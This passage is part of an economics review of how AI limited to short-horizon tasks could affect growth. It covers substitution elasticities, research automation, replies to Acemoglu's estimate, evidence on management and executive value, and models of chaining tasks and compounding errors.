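The review also covers a case where machines can build more machines without people, but consumer goods still require human labor. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between machines and people in making consumer goods is exactly 1, consumption grows at a fixed fraction of the growth rate of machines. If σ is lower, the supply of human labor limits consumption however many machines there are, so machines could multiply quickly while consumer goods improved slowly.

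The case in which σ equals 1 is easy to calculate. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, considers an economy where computers do all the mental work and people keep some of the physical work forever. The same algebra applies if people keep the long-horizon work instead. With β as the share of income that goes to human work,

growth = (1−β) × growth in computing power + β × growth in people's number and productivity

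If tasks done by people make up a fifth of the economy and computing power grows by 20% a year, that growth in computing power adds 16 percentage points to annual economic growth for as long as it continues. As in the static calculation, tasks that AI never learns to do put no ceiling on output when σ is 1.

### Why automating research changes the result

In most of these models, automating production raises output once, up to a ceiling. New ideas raise output further because they improve the machines, let machines do more tasks, and can make people better at the work that only people can do. If AI also automates research, these improvements come faster, and part of the extra output pays for still more research.

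Automating research alone may achieve less. Trammell and Korinek conclude that it could speed up growth if many automated researchers can work in parallel, but growth may stay limited if something else constrains research. Jones gives an example of such a constraint in a paper with the same title as the May talk. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Choosing what to research is long-horizon work, so AI limited to short-horizon tasks would speed up only part of the loop.

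Jones and Tonetti's equation for ideas shows how much a partial speed-up might be worth. They assume that ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows:

growth rate of ideas = constant × research effort / (stock of ideas)³

Once the stock of ideas has doubled, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same rate. Suppose research effort grows by 3% a year, which is enough to keep ideas growing at 1%, and limited AI then gives that effort a one-time fivefold boost. Idea growth jumps to 5% and then fades. The stock of ideas is 27% above its old path after ten years and 50% above after 30 years, and it never gets more than 71% above.

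In the private business forecast, a burst of research that produced 27% more ideas would make people only about 13% better at their tasks. It would make machines about 2.7 times as productive at the tasks they already do, but the output of those tasks is already plentiful.

Economists disagree about whether faster research would raise growth permanently. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, expect the boost from automating goods and services to end once every firm has adopted AI, but the boost from new ideas to last. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, similarly distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raised growth only until everyone had one, from inventions with longer-lasting effects. They regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question. In Jones and Tonetti's equation, a permanent rise in growth requires research effort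 to keep growing faster than before, so a one-time speed-up isn't enough.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

In the lowest well-known forecast, *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise TFP by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. He uses a much simpler calculation, multiplying the share of the economy whose tasks AI could affect by the average saving on those tasks. Aghion and Bunel split the formula into four parts and, using other studies, get a result about ten times as large.

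| | Inputs close to Acemoglu's | Aghion and Bunel's main case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those worth automating | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |

The first two rows account for most of the gap. The 23% comes from a study that compared the cost of using computer vision with the cost of human workers. Aghion and Bunel object that this share will rise as computing gets cheaper, reaching about 50% within ten years if costs fall by 22% a year. Their estimates of extra growth range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, with 0.68 in the main case. Comparing AI with earlier waves of technology, they get 0.8 points if it resembles the American computer boom and 1.3 if it resembles electricity in Europe.

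Other replies give similar estimates. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief estimate 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to an abstract reposted on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (*奇跡か伝説か*, 2025). *AI Economics* (2026) reports that Anthropic arrived at 0.7 to 1.8 points by applying the same basic accounting as Acemoglu to records of how people use its model Claude.

None of these estimates is close to transformative. Even 1.8 points a year is an ordinary boost from a new technology. The estimates are low because they assume that AI affects a limited share of tasks and saves a modest part of the cost of each. Aghion and Bunel took their savings from experiments with early chatbots and coding assistants, and they left out the automation of research. The formula is also reliable only for small changes, and it doesn't include σ, which hardly matters for changes that small. We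 therefore can't infer from Acemoglu's 0.66% what would happen if AI did every short-horizon task almost for free.

Acemoglu's second estimate is closer to an argument about horizons. Acemoglu points out that the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn, while some of AI's later effects will have to come from harder tasks, where the right decision depends heavily on context and there are "no objective outcome measures from which to learn successful performance". Allowing for this reduces the estimated ten-year gain to less than 0.53%.

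Many long-horizon tasks fit this description, but the two categories differ. The appliance company can measure exactly how many ovens it sold, but it gets that number three years too late to train anyone on the choice. A teacher can judge the tone of an essay in a minute without any objective measure. The reduction is small mainly because the original estimate was small. If AI could otherwise transform the economy, the loss from excluding the hard-to-learn tasks would be far larger than 0.13%.

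### Where the forecasts part ways

Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of its disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to the date when robots can do general human labor. The author expects this around 2030, while Jones and Tonetti's main forecast implies the 2040s or later. After that date, the author argues, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks (σ) stops mattering because the remaining bottlenecks will be things like energy. This argument doesn't cover AI that never learns long-horizon work, since people would then remain the bottleneck by assumption, but its point about the speed of automation still applies.

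In Jones and Tonetti's formula, growth depends heavily on how fast tasks are automated. If AI takes over four fifths of the tasks people do today and σ is 0.3, output rises about tenfold, the same ceiling as in the static calculation. At the historical pace of 1.7% of remaining tasks a year, automating that many tasks takes about 95 years and adds around 2.4 percentage points to annual growth. If it takes ten years, growth is about 26% a year. Both results assume that machines improve fast enough to keep capital's share of income steady, a demanding assumption over only ten years. At the investment rate Jones and Tonetti use, the stock of machines initially grows by only 3% a year, so nearly all the gain would have to come from better machines.

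A low σ can also make the total gain small. In another of their calculations, AI becomes infinitely productive at half of the work people do, which accounts for a third of GDP. GDP rises by 18% if σ is 0.3, rises by 50% if σ is 0.5, and more than triples if σ is 0.75. These figures assume that the people AI replaces add nothing to the rest of the economy. Bayesian Investor reports that Jones and Tonetti have since lowered σ again, to 0.2.

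In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticizes how the model treats innovation. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task by a fixed rule, whereas real companies would spend heavily on fixing whatever was holding them back, as American firms did with energy after the oil shocks. The appliance company might pay for better sales forecasts or for ways to bring an oven to market in six months. Coey is right that the model leaves this out, but such spending would probably produce results more slowly for long-horizon judgment than it did for fuel. An engineer can measure a furnace's fuel use in an afternoon, but it takes years to find out whether a new method of choosing products works.

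Coey also questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task alone, which means better machines never help people with the work they keep. An executive who has AI prepare ten costed plans before a decision may decide better, or at least sooner. If that effect is large, people's productivity at long-horizon work would grow faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti assume, and the economy would also grow faster after AI had reached its limit. Coey adds that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

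The remaining dispute is about how well past growth predicts the effects of AI. Jones suggests in the May slides that the great inventions of the past 150 years may have kept growth from slowing, and that AI could be just the next one. Trammell and Korinek reply to this kind of argument that steady growth is recent, since growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. Bayesian Investor adds that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect on them.

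Among the industries Jones and Tonetti studied, computer manufacturing automated fastest, with machines taking over about 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. To automate four fifths of all human tasks in ten years, the whole economy would have to automate about four times as fast as that.

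## How much work is long-horizon and what it is worth

Most of the ceilings calculated so far assume that people keep a fifth of the work, but that figure was only an example. No statistical agency records how long people wait to learn whether their work was good, so economists can only infer the long-horizon share from how long tasks take, who does them and what those people earn.

### Sorting tasks by length

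The most direct attempt to measure how much work is long-horizon uses O*NET, a US government database of the tasks in each occupation. Researchers wanted to know how much ordinary jobs demand "sequential coherence", the ability to perform consistently over a long series of steps. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate how long a person would need for each task that someone could do remotely, and adjusted the prompt until the answers roughly matched a hundred estimates they had made by hand. By these estimates, about 80% of the tasks take eight hours or less, few take more than a week, and only a handful take more than six months.

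An AI that could do any task that takes up to a working week would therefore cover nearly the whole list. But the estimates, like METR's time horizons, count working time but not the wait for results, so they can't show how much of the work is long-horizon. They also depend on how O*NET words its entries. Teaching economic theories is a single entry, although a course lasts a semester and the teacher has to adjust it as students fall behind. Gemini's estimate for doing research and publishing the findings ran from 40 hours to a year.

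A count of tasks also leaves out how much time people spend on each and what that time is worth. Weighting tasks by time and pay can change the total considerably. Bouquet (2026) calculates that tasks exposed to software built on language models make up about 52% of the wage bill but only 42% of employment. The difference may be larger for long-horizon work, because the people who make a company's biggest decisions tend to earn far more than average.

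### What managers earn

Managers' pay is a cruder measure, but the data on it are much better. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), 11.1 million of 155.5 million employees were managers in May 2025. The average manager earned $145,260, compared with $69,770 for the average employee. Managers therefore held about 7% of the jobs and received about 15% of the wages. Chief executives received only about 0.5% of the wages.

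The 15% figure errs in both directions as an estimate of long-horizon work. It includes people who run funeral homes and preschools, who probably spend much of the week on rosters, complaints and suppliers. It excludes scientists who choose what to study and owners of unincorporated businesses, who make all of their firms' long-term decisions. It also leaves out bonuses that aren't tied to production, which can be a large part of an executive's pay.

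Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, also estimated management's share of firms' total costs, using American tax records. They treated each firm's best-paid employees as its managers. The share was 5% when they counted the top 1% of employees and 21% when they counted the top 10%. They used a 10% share in their own model.

If σ is 0.5 and the long-horizon share is 15%, output can rise to at most about 44 times its present level. The ceiling is 400 times with a 5% share and 11 times with a 30% share. If nobody could move into long-horizon work from other jobs, the ceiling would be less than 7 times with a 15% share and 20 times with a 5% share. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how much better some people are at long-horizon work than others.

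### Factories, looms and call centers

The largest body of evidence on management comes from the World Management Survey, which grew out of *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (Bloom and Van Reenen, 2006). Interviewers telephone factory managers, ask open questions, such as how the plant monitors production, and score 18 practices from one to five. The manager doesn't know about the scoring, and the interviewer doesn't know how well the firm is doing. By 2014 the survey covered more than 11,000 firms in 34 countries.

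Bloom and colleagues found that firms with management scores one standard deviation higher produced about 37% more per worker. The difference shrank to about 16% after they controlled for machinery, education and other features of each firm. They attribute about 30% of the productivity gap between a country's best and worst firms to management practices. Within a narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top has almost twice the total factor productivity of one near the bottom. Closing 30% of that gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, would make the less productive plant about 23% more productive.

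Well-managed firms may simply have better products or luckier locations. To isolate the effect of management, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms and compared them with plants that received none. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and the plants held less inventory. Within three years, the firms had opened more plants. Most owners had passed up these gains because they did not know about the practices or did not realize how much they would help.

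*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. Two of the most common reasons given for dropping practices were that a manager had left and that the directors had no time.

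The original study also concluded that limits on managerial time had kept well-run firms in the industry from expanding and driving badly run ones out of business. Automating short-horizon tasks might relieve much of this apparent bottleneck in long-horizon work, because a director who no longer has to check inventory and machine stoppages has more time to plan the next plant.

Supervisors lower down also make a measurable difference. *The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) studied a large company where employees did routine service work on computers that recorded their output. The data covered 23,878 workers and 1,940 bosses over five years, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the paper. The average worker completed 10.3 units of work an hour. Workers completed about 1.3 more units an hour under a boss in the top 10% than under one in the bottom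 10%. For a typical team of nine, replacing the worse boss with the better one would raise total output slightly more than adding another worker.

Lazear and Shaw also reported, in an earlier version of the paper, that a boss's main activity was teaching lasting skills. Some of this teaching is longer-term work, but much of it is coaching that AI could give during a shift, since the next day's output shows whether it helped.

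### Chief executives

Top executives spend more of their time on decisions that take years to judge, and researchers have found their contributions much harder to measure. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 executives who worked for at least three years at each of two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. If an executive made many acquisitions at one firm and then many at the next, the executive was more likely to be the reason than either firm was.

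Accounting for who the executives were let the statistical model explain more of the variation in firms' behavior, by over four percentage points on average. The effect was especially large for acquisitions and diversification, which are clearly long-horizon decisions, and for dividends and cost-cutting. Firms' profitability also differed by executive, and executives with better results earned more.

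These findings have not held up well. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the analysis and mostly got weaker effects. They then randomly assigned executives to firms where those executives had never worked, and the made-up careers "explained" firms' behavior about as well as the real ones did. With enough executives and only a few years of data on each, the method seems to find a personal style in almost any dataset.

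Unexpected deaths provide a cleaner test, because boards don't choose when they happen. Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017) examined 240 sudden deaths of American chief executives from 1950 to 2009 and found that share prices moved more, up or down, in the later decades. Investors had evidently come to believe that who ran a company mattered more. But a share price on the day after a death reflects what investors expect before they know how the successor will perform.

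Bandiera, Prat and colleagues (2020), in *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, recorded how 1,114 chief executives in six countries spent their time. Some mostly held high-level meetings that brought several departments together, while others mostly met individually with people from core functions such as production. Firms that hired the first kind did better, but a new chief executive took about three years to make a difference. The researchers concluded that the gap came from bad matches between executives and firms, not from the first kind being better for every firm. If so, much of the value lies in the board's choice of whom to hire, which is a long-horizon decision.

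Gabaix and Landier (2008) showed in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* that small differences in talent among top executives can lead to large differences in pay. In their model, the best executives work for the largest firms, where a given improvement in decisions is worth the most money. They calculated that replacing the 250th-best chief executive with the best one would raise the firm's value by only 0.016%. At a company worth $100 billion, that is still $16 million, so the company can reasonably pay millions more for a slightly better executive.

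The 0.016% figure depends on the assumption that firms compete for talent and pay what it is worth. It also compares two people who are among the best in the country, so it does not measure what the firm would lose if someone unqualified took over. Dessein and Santos, in *Managerial Style and Attention*, suggest why small differences in expertise could have larger effects. In their model of a complex business, managers concentrate on what they already know best, and two people with slightly different backgrounds can run the same firm in very different ways.

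### Separating quick management from slow

Much of what managers do is short-horizon. If an oven line at the appliance company starts producing faulty doors, a good manager notices the same day, finds the cause and knows by the end of the week whether the repair worked. AI could do most of that, apart from any physical work. The same manager may also have to make long-horizon decisions, such as whether the plant should still be open in five years.

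The table gives rough guesses at how soon people can judge different kinds of managerial work.

| Work | When people can usually judge it | Does the World Management Survey score it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking output and fixing faults | Hours to weeks | Yes |
| Setting and adjusting targets | Weeks to months | Yes |
| Hiring, promoting and rewarding people | Months to years | Only whether the firm does it systematically |
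| Pricing and marketing | Days to months | No |
| Opening and closing plants | Years | No |
| Choosing new products and research | Years | No |

In *World Management Survey at 18* (2021), Scur, Sadun and colleagues, who run the survey, describe the practices it scores as simple and "not strategic". They left out innovation, finance and decisions to open or close plants because those are harder to grade from worse to better. A firm that makes highly original products might do worse with strict targets at every step.

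Nearly all the measured gains from better management could therefore come from work with quick feedback. The Indian plants improved within a year by holding less inventory and producing better cloth. Lazear and colleagues measured supervisors only by their workers' daily output. Bloom and colleagues attribute 30% of the productivity gap to management, and most of that share could also come from monitoring and targets. Practices for managing people are the main exception.

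Strategy, hiring and investment might account for anything from almost none to most of the remaining 70%. That remainder also reflects better machines, inventions, higher prices, luck and errors in the data, and nobody has separated these effects. The data also can't reliably show how much each practice contributes to the part that the survey explains because, according to Scur and colleagues, firms that score well on one practice tend to score well on all the others.

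Slow decisions can also determine how well a firm does its quick work. Scur and colleagues cite a study by Lemos and Scur in which firms that passed control to a relative of the previous chief executive, rather than to a professional manager, ended up with management scores almost one standard deviation lower. In India, raising the score by one standard deviation increased productivity by about 10%. A poor choice of successor could therefore lower a firm's productivity by nearly that much through bad monitoring and badly chosen targets alone. If AI handled the monitoring no matter who was in charge, a poor choice would do less damage. Automating short-horizon tasks can thus lower the stakes of some long-horizon decisions.

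### What wages and track records conceal

Long-horizon work can contribute a lot even if it earns a small share of wages. Wages reflect what one more hour of work would add, given how much of it a firm already has. The first hours can be worth far more. The appliance company would have no use for its engineers if nobody decided what to make, but it may gain little from hiring a tenth person to think about strategy.

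When tasks are complements, output can depend on long-horizon work much more than its share of wages suggests. Suppose long-horizon work receives 15% of wages and σ is 0.5. Losing half of this work would reduce output by 13%, and losing nine tenths would reduce it by 57%. If short-horizon work were a perfect substitute, losing nine tenths would reduce output by only 13.5%. The ceiling calculations already account for this through σ, so the wage share is still the right input for them.

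Wages also exclude what people earn from good judgment as owners. The founder of a company that becomes worth billions may have drawn a small salary and received almost all of the reward in shares. Some of that reward is a return on capital or on being early, and economists have no reliable way to separate that part from the return on good decisions.

Successful founders and executives may also owe more to luck than their results suggest. Suppose a thousand executives each make five big decisions by tossing a coin, with an even chance of being right each time. About 31 will be right all five times. They will probably get the best jobs and admiring profiles, and anyone who studies only successful companies will conclude that strategic skill is very valuable.

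Short-horizon work gives people enough results to separate skill from chance, but long-horizon work rarely does. If an executive makes the right choice 60% of the time, a researcher would need about 150 decisions to have an 80% chance of showing, by the usual statistical standard, that the executive does better than a coin flip. A programmer can test that many small changes in a few days. A company that makes one major product decision a year would need about 150 years, and its market would change many times in that period.

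The studies of executives can't establish that experienced executives do no better than chance. If that were true, AI could make their decisions at no loss, and much of the apparent bottleneck would disappear. But nearly everyone in the studies had spent decades working toward a top job, and boards had chosen them over other candidates. They may differ little from one another because they are all good at the work. Comparing them doesn't show how well an invoice clerk, or an AI with no experience of delayed results, would choose the appliance company's next oven.

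## Dividing long projects into short tasks

An appliance company might need three years to bring a new oven to market, but nobody spends three years on a single task. An engineer works on a door hinge for a day, a buyer compares steel prices for an afternoon, and a manager uses both results to decide what the engineer and the buyer should do next. People carry out every long project this way. If AI could do each piece, the company would not need an AI that could plan three years ahead. An organizer would only have to divide the project, hand out the pieces and combine the results.

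The strongest argument for expecting large economic effects from short-horizon AI is that long projects can be divided into short tasks. This seems to be true of the organizer's work too. Deciding which oven to make involves surveying customers, estimating costs, building a mock-up and comparing sales forecasts, and a person can check each of these within days. American job descriptions already list work as small tasks. By the estimates in the previous section, about 80% of the tasks that people could do remotely take eight hours or less.

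Epoch AI objects that, by this argument, an AI that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, since people can in principle split any job into one-second actions. That conclusion is absurd because splitting a job creates new problems. Each piece depends on context from the others, and it is hard to tell which piece caused the final success or failure, a difficulty researchers call credit assignment.

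Even a short task can need a lot of context. Language models write emails faster than any person, yet most people still write their own. An Epoch AI author reviewed some recent emails and listed what had kept AI from handling them. Answering one about a job required knowing whether the author wanted it, and answering another required knowing what people had said in an earlier conversation about a project. Giving AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording everything people say at work would raise privacy and security problems.

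Dividing a project into smaller tasks increases the total time spent on briefing. An engineer who takes a week to design an oven door may need an hour's briefing. If a hundred engineers each design a hundredth of the door, each needs much the same briefing and also needs to know what the other 99 are doing.

Credit assignment, or working out which tasks caused a result, is harder to fix. Suppose the new oven doesn't sell, even though the survey reached the right households, the engineers met their specification and the price matched the survey results. Every task passed its check, but the survey may have included the wrong question, or a rival may have cut its prices. If the project was split into 500 tasks, the company has only one result from which to judge all of them and the decision to split the project that way. Each worker gets quick feedback on one task, but the company still waits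 three years to learn whether these were the right tasks.

### What each division costs

Economists have asked how far work should be divided since the field's early days. Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin factory where ten workers split pin-making into about 18 operations and together made some 48,000 pins a day, while one untrained person working alone might not have made 20. Smith thought the size of the market limited how far work could be divided. For example, a village that buys a few hundred pins a year can't keep anyone busy full-time putting heads on them.

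Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. In their model, n people work as a team, and each person's job gets narrower as n rises:

output per person = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of specializing, which grows with n and with H, the general knowledge people can draw on. C is the cost of coordination, including breakdowns in communication and conflicts of interest. The team should keep dividing the work until one more specialist would add as much to C as to B. If it reaches that point before the size of the market limits specialization, a bigger market makes no difference. A large city, for example, has many pediatricians who do much the same work, although it has enough patients for each of them to specialize further.

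Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, express a similar trade-off as a formula for what a job costs a firm. (Demirer also co-wrote the study of GitHub developers described earlier.)

cost of a job = (sum of the skills it needs) × (working time + time spent handing over)

A firm pays for all of a worker's skills even while the worker does something easy. Suppose designing a heating element takes ten hours and four units of skill, and documenting it takes five hours and one other unit. An engineer who does both needs all five units for fifteen hours, which costs 5 × 15 = 75. If an assistant writes the documentation instead, the cost is 4 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 45, plus 4 for every hour the engineer spends on the handover. Splitting the job saves money only if the handover takes less than seven and a half hours.

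Work is easiest to hand over at a natural stopping point, such as a finished design or a signed specification, and hardest in the middle of a task, because the next worker then has to reconstruct what the last one was thinking. Much of the oven project has good stopping points, but choosing the oven has few, because whoever reads the surveys needs to know what the engineers can build, and the engineers need to know why customers complained about the last model.

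AI changes both the benefit of specializing and the effort of coordinating specialists, which Becker and Murphy weigh against each other. People specialize partly because they have limited time to learn, but a single model can write code, read contracts and check invoices, so AI benefits less from specializing. Copies of a model can also read an entire project file in minutes, which makes handovers easier. Demirer and colleagues conclude that it isn't possible to predict from theory alone whether AI will make people's jobs broader or narrower.

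### Chains that people check only at the end

Dividing work also creates more results to check. The model of Demirer and colleagues centers on a way to avoid most of these checks. They treat production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. A person can do a step by hand, or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several steps in a row, passing each result straight to the next step, while a person checks only the last one. They call such a run a chain. For example, a data scientist might choose a business question by hand, then have AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft a report. The data scientist would check only the report before presenting it in person.

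If the result is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again. The expected human time is therefore

(time to request and check one attempt) / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where each q is the chance that AI gets that step right. The following example comes from the paper, with its units of time read as minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to request and check one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time if AI does only this step |
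|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening step | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle step | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Closing step | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the faster option for each step separately, a person does the opening and middle steps and AI does the closing one, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three as a chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. The firm should therefore give AI the middle step, even though AI is much worse at it than a person. If a person did it, someone would also have to spend 25 minutes doing or checking the opening step, whereas nobody looks at that step's result in the chain.

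This chain fails about three times in four, so success takes about four attempts on average. That is acceptable when checking an attempt takes four minutes. If the only reliable check were the oven's sales, four attempts would take 12 years. Chains can therefore save a lot of human time on short-horizon tasks without shortening the wait for the results of long-horizon work. The model also assumes that the final check catches every failure and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one.

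The model also implies that gains from better AI come in jumps. In an example with only the middle and closing steps, α measures AI's quality, and AI succeeds with probability α at the closing step and α¹¹ at the middle one. Below an α of 0.5, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the closing step, and the total time falls slowly from 14 minutes to 10.3. Above 0.92, it is faster to have AI do both steps as a chain, and the time falls to four minutes as α approaches 1. A small improvement in AI saves almost 30 times as much time just above 0.92 as it does just below. Small gains from today's AI are therefore weak evidence about the gains from slightly better AI.

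The order of the steps also matters. In another example, two steps suit AI and two don't. If they alternate, the firm does everything by hand in 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are adjacent, AI can do them as a chain, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Long-horizon decisions could break up chains in the same way. If people make these decisions at the start of a project, AI can do the rest in long runs. But if each week's work raises a new question about what customers will want in three years, AI has to keep stopping for an answer.

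To test the model, Demirer and colleagues combined O\*NET's task lists with Anthropic's records of which tasks people do with Claude. Tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when the researchers shuffled them at random. Compared with similar tasks in other jobs, a task was about four or five percentage points more likely to involve AI if the task immediately before or after it did, a sizable difference given that only 13% of all tasks involved AI. In jobs where the tasks suited to AI were scattered, people tended to use AI for a smaller share of their work.

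This is modest support for the model. O\*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini guess the order. Runs were also longer than chance would produce in a catalog of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, but they averaged only 1.16 tasks. Two neighboring tasks count as a run even if a person checked each one, so the results show that AI use clusters but not that firms skip the checks in between. The O\*NET runs averaged 1.45 tasks, so more than half must have been a single task.

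### How errors add up

If AI does each step correctly 99% of the time, it will get 100 steps in a row right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If checks after each step catch nine errors in ten and someone corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that all 100 steps end up right rises to about 90%.

| Steps in the project | No checks (1% errors per step) | Checks catch 9 errors in 10 | Checks catch 99 errors in 100 |
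|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |

A project with ten times as many steps needs a remaining error rate ten times lower to be equally reliable.

Splitting a project into short tasks doesn't make an AI more likely to get it right unless someone checks the pieces. Epoch AI extended METR's curve of success rate against task length for an early-2025 model that could do one-hour tasks half the time, and calculated that it could do tasks of less than a minute 99% of the time. Its 99% horizon was about a hundredth of its 50% horizon, though METR warns that it has too little data for reliable estimates at such high success rates. If the same ratio holds for an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, that AI has a 99% chance of success on a 24-minute task. It would get all of a hundred such tasks right 37% of the time, compared with 50%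 for the same 40 hours of work done as a single task.

The chaining formula can be used to work out how often people should check. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, q, and every check takes the same time, t. For a chain of n steps, human time per step is

t / (n × qⁿ)

People waste time checking very short chains, which are nearly always right, while very long chains fail so often that people have to check many attempts. Human time per step is lowest when n equals −1/ln(q), which is about 100 steps if AI is 99% reliable at each step and about 1,000 if it is 99.9% reliable. Chains of that length fail almost two times in three, but the model includes only human time, so letting AI try again is still worthwhile.

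These calculations assume that errors are independent and that a check can reveal them. When AI checks AI, both may make the same mistakes. Many errors in long-horizon work also stay hidden until the end. Suppose half of the errors in the oven project, such as a badly chosen survey question, are discovered only when the oven goes on sale. Even if checks catch all the other errors, 0.5% of steps will still go wrong, and the chance of getting 100 steps right will be at most 61%.

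### When poor work on one task spoils the rest

Most work varies in quality rather than being either right or wrong. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer described production in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of all the others. He called this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When machines take over some of the tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others and does them better. Suppose a manager does five tasks, each at 80% of the best possible quality. Together they produce 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the best possible result. If AI takes over four of the tasks at the same 80% quality, and the manager's full attention raises the fifth to 95%, the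 result improves to 39%. If AI did its four tasks at only 75%, the result would fall to 30%.

If AI did its four tasks perfectly, the result would be 95%. Improving the manager's work would also matter more, because each percentage point of quality would add a full point to the result, compared with about 0.4 points when AI does each of its tasks at 80%. Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise workers' income for this reason. They also find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating another, so firms may need to adopt AI for several tasks at once even if the technology improves smoothly.

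Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar point in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who can put more care into strategy because they no longer review documents. Whether clients get better strategy is an empirical question, and Gans calls for data on how people divide their time before and after adopting AI, the quality of their work on the tasks they keep, and whether firms adopt AI in packages.

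Extra time probably improves long-horizon work less than other work. A lawyer who spends longer on a contract can find more of its mistakes. An executive who spends five times as long choosing an oven can read more reports, but still won't know how the company's last two choices will turn out.

### Firms that redesigned work around AI

If the gains depend on how the steps fit together, a firm that reorganizes its work should gain more than one that adds AI to existing jobs. Factories similarly gained more from electric motors after they changed their layouts. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning tested this prediction in *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups.

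In *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, all the startups received access to leading AI models, credits for using them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganized their teams, production and business models around AI. The others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mainly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. They sought 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labor did not change. Both groups had the same tools and training, so these differences must have come from knowing where to use AI.

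The largest revenue gains went to startups in the top tenth, so the typical firm probably gained much less. Such young firms can also start with no revenue, as did one startup that built a series of AI steps to sort documents, check compliance and price bids, and reached $40,000 during the ten-week program. A large appliance maker has plants, contracts and habits that a new firm doesn't. Ten weeks is also too short to tell whether a new strategy was good. But the experiment is evidence that people can quickly find and test at least some ways of reorganizing work.

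Kim and Koning (2026) found in *AI-Native Firms* that startups built around AI had hierarchies half a level of seniority flatter than those of other startups, and about the same valuations. Many had built AI into the products they sold instead of only giving their staff AI tools. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because founders chose how to organize their firms, and valuations depend on investors' guesses about the future.

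A firm also needs to give AI the context that Epoch AI describes. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces productivity gains from AI to lasting knowledge of how a particular firm works, which its employees build up by learning on the job. A competitor can buy the same model but would have to build up that knowledge itself.

### Why the second half of a job may be worth more

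Doing one task often makes people better at another. The economist Philip Trammell argues in *Workflows and Automation* (2026) that this is a reason firms hire people for whole jobs instead of paying them by the task. It also means that automating the first few tasks in a closely connected group may increase output only slightly.

In a post quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity*, Trammell imagines a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. AI takes over the writing, but the programmer now has to debug unfamiliar code. If debugging takes twice as long as a result, it fills the whole day and AI saves no time. If the programmer debugs at 80% of the previous speed, debugging takes 62.5% of the day, so AI saves 37.5% of the day instead of the 50% it would save if debugging hadn't slowed. Trammell cites a study by Judy Shen and Alex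 Tamkin that found roughly this effect. Once AI can also do the debugging, it frees the entire day.

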